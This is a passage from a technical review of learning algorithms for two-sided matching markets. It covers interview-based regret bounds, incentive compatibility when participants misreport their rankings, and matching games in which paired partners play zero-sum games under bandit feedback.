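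Liu, Wang and colleagues do not consider misreporting. Nobody could lie in their experiment, because the comparisons came from stored scores. On a labour platform, the participants would supply the comparisons themselves, and someone on either side could stall by answering at random, which looks the same as being nearly indifferent.

### Cheap interviews

*Two-Sided Time-Independent Regret for Matching Markets with Limited Interviews* lets both sides learn from interviews, such as trial tasks or short calls, which take less effort than a full match. In each round, every agent interviews two arms and then applies to one of them. Each interview gives both sides a noisy signal, but only a match brings a reward.

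In every round, the planner runs Gale–Shapley on average rewards from both sides. Each agent interviews its assigned arm and one from a rotation, so it sees every arm at least once every K rounds. After t rounds, it has at least about t/K samples of each arm, and the probability that it misorders two arms whose means differ by Δ is at most a constant times exp(−tΔ²/(2K)). Summing over all rounds, the expected number of rounds in which it misorders them is at most on the order of K/Δ², however large T is.

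An explore-first planner needs about log T samples because it must be almost certain before it commits. With interviews, agents keep learning throughout, so they can correct early mistakes. In the three-agent market, p3 keeps interviewing a1 even if it is never matched with a1. Using the paper's constants, p3 misranks a1 and a3 in at most about 9,600 rounds on average.

Theorem 3.1 gives an upper bound of order NK² / Δ² on each agent's *optimal* regret, where Δ is the smallest gap between an agent's optimal match and any other arm, or between an arm's pessimal match and any other agent. The paper also gives a lower bound of order NK / Δ². Its argument assumes that an agent must apply to an arm to learn how the arm ranks it, even though interviews already inform the arms and the planner sees their rankings.

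Interviews cost nothing in this model. If each had a fixed cost, the total would grow in proportion to T, and the planner would have to hold interviews less often as time went on.

In the versions without a planner, an arm can also choose to stay vacant for a round. In the two-agent example, a1 may discover that it prefers p1 when p1 no longer applies to it. If a1 drops p2 and stays vacant, p2 moves to a2, a2 drops p1, and p1 returns to a1.

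### Who gains by lying when interviews are free?

The paper's appendix discusses incentives only for the versions without a planner. There, the rules count as incentive compatible for one side if the market settles on that side's best stable matching when everyone follows them. If there is only one stable matching, the rules meet this condition for both sides whenever the market settles on a stable matching. If there are several, the rules can fail to meet it for either side.

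This definition does not measure what a participant would gain by departing from the rules. The proof for markets with a single stable matching assumes that the market still settles after someone deviates, so it does not rule out that a participant could profit by keeping the market from settling.

A short argument gives a stronger result for agents when there is a planner. If everyone else ranks by averages, the total expected reward an agent can gain by lying stays below a limit that does not depend on T. The rotation of interviews does not depend on anyone's reports, so the other participants learn their true rankings whatever the agent says. The expected number of rounds in which any of them has a wrong ranking is at most of order NK³ / Δ², where Δ is now the smallest gap between any participant's mean rewards from two partners. In all other rounds, the agent can get nothing better than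 its optimal match by lying, and honesty already brings it close to that match.

The same argument applies to an arm with only one stable partner. An arm with several stable partners can gain in every round, as university U does in Dubins and Freedman's example, so its total gain can grow in proportion to T.

### When partners play a game

In all these models, an agent's average reward from a partner is fixed. In *Learning in Matching Games with Bandit Feedback* (Athanasopoulos and Dimitrakakis, 2025), it depends on the partners' actions. The planner matches the agents, and each pair then plays a zero-sum game, in which one partner's gain is the other's loss. The partners do not know the payoffs in advance, but each sees its own reward and the other's action.

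In the paper's example, agent p can play one of these games:

| Partner | Payoffs to p if p plays its first action | Payoffs to p if p plays its second action | Value to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 or −1 | −1 or 1 | 0 |
| a2 | 1 or 1 | 1 or 0 | 1 |

The two numbers in each cell correspond to the partner's two actions. With a1, p can do no better than choose at random and average 0. With a2, p's first action always earns 1. Agent p therefore prefers a2, but a2 loses 1 from the match and will accept it only if being alone is just as bad.

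An outcome is a *matching equilibrium* if everyone likes their match at least as much as being alone, matched partners play a Nash equilibrium of their game, and no two people could both gain by leaving their partners and playing an equilibrium with each other. When the payoffs are known, Gale–Shapley finds such an outcome if everyone ranks potential partners by the value of the game they would play together.

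While learning, participants use an upper confidence bound for every payoff. They rank partners by the value of the games with these optimistic payoffs, then play the strategy that guarantees the most under the same payoffs. Athanasopoulos and Dimitrakakis measure regret by adapting Subset Instability, the subsidy measure of Jagadeesan and colleagues, to these games. If agents have x actions and arms have y, the expected total regret over T rounds is at most of order √(T · N · K · x · y), ignoring logarithms. Giving both sides three actions instead of one therefore triples the bound. When total regret is low, partners earn close to the value of their game, but they may not have learned equilibrium strategies.

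The paper assumes honest rankings and proves nothing about misreporting. As with ordinary Gale–Shapley, the side that receives proposals could gain by submitting a false ranking if there are several stable matchings. Athanasopoulos and Dimitrakakis suggest that a platform could enforce honesty by observing the rewards and computing the rankings itself.

That would not stop participants from exploiting their partners during play. In one simulation, participants on one side knew all the payoffs and their partners' strategies, and ranked partners by how much they could take from them. Total instability still grew more slowly than T, but in larger markets with more actions it was higher than when both sides followed the algorithm.
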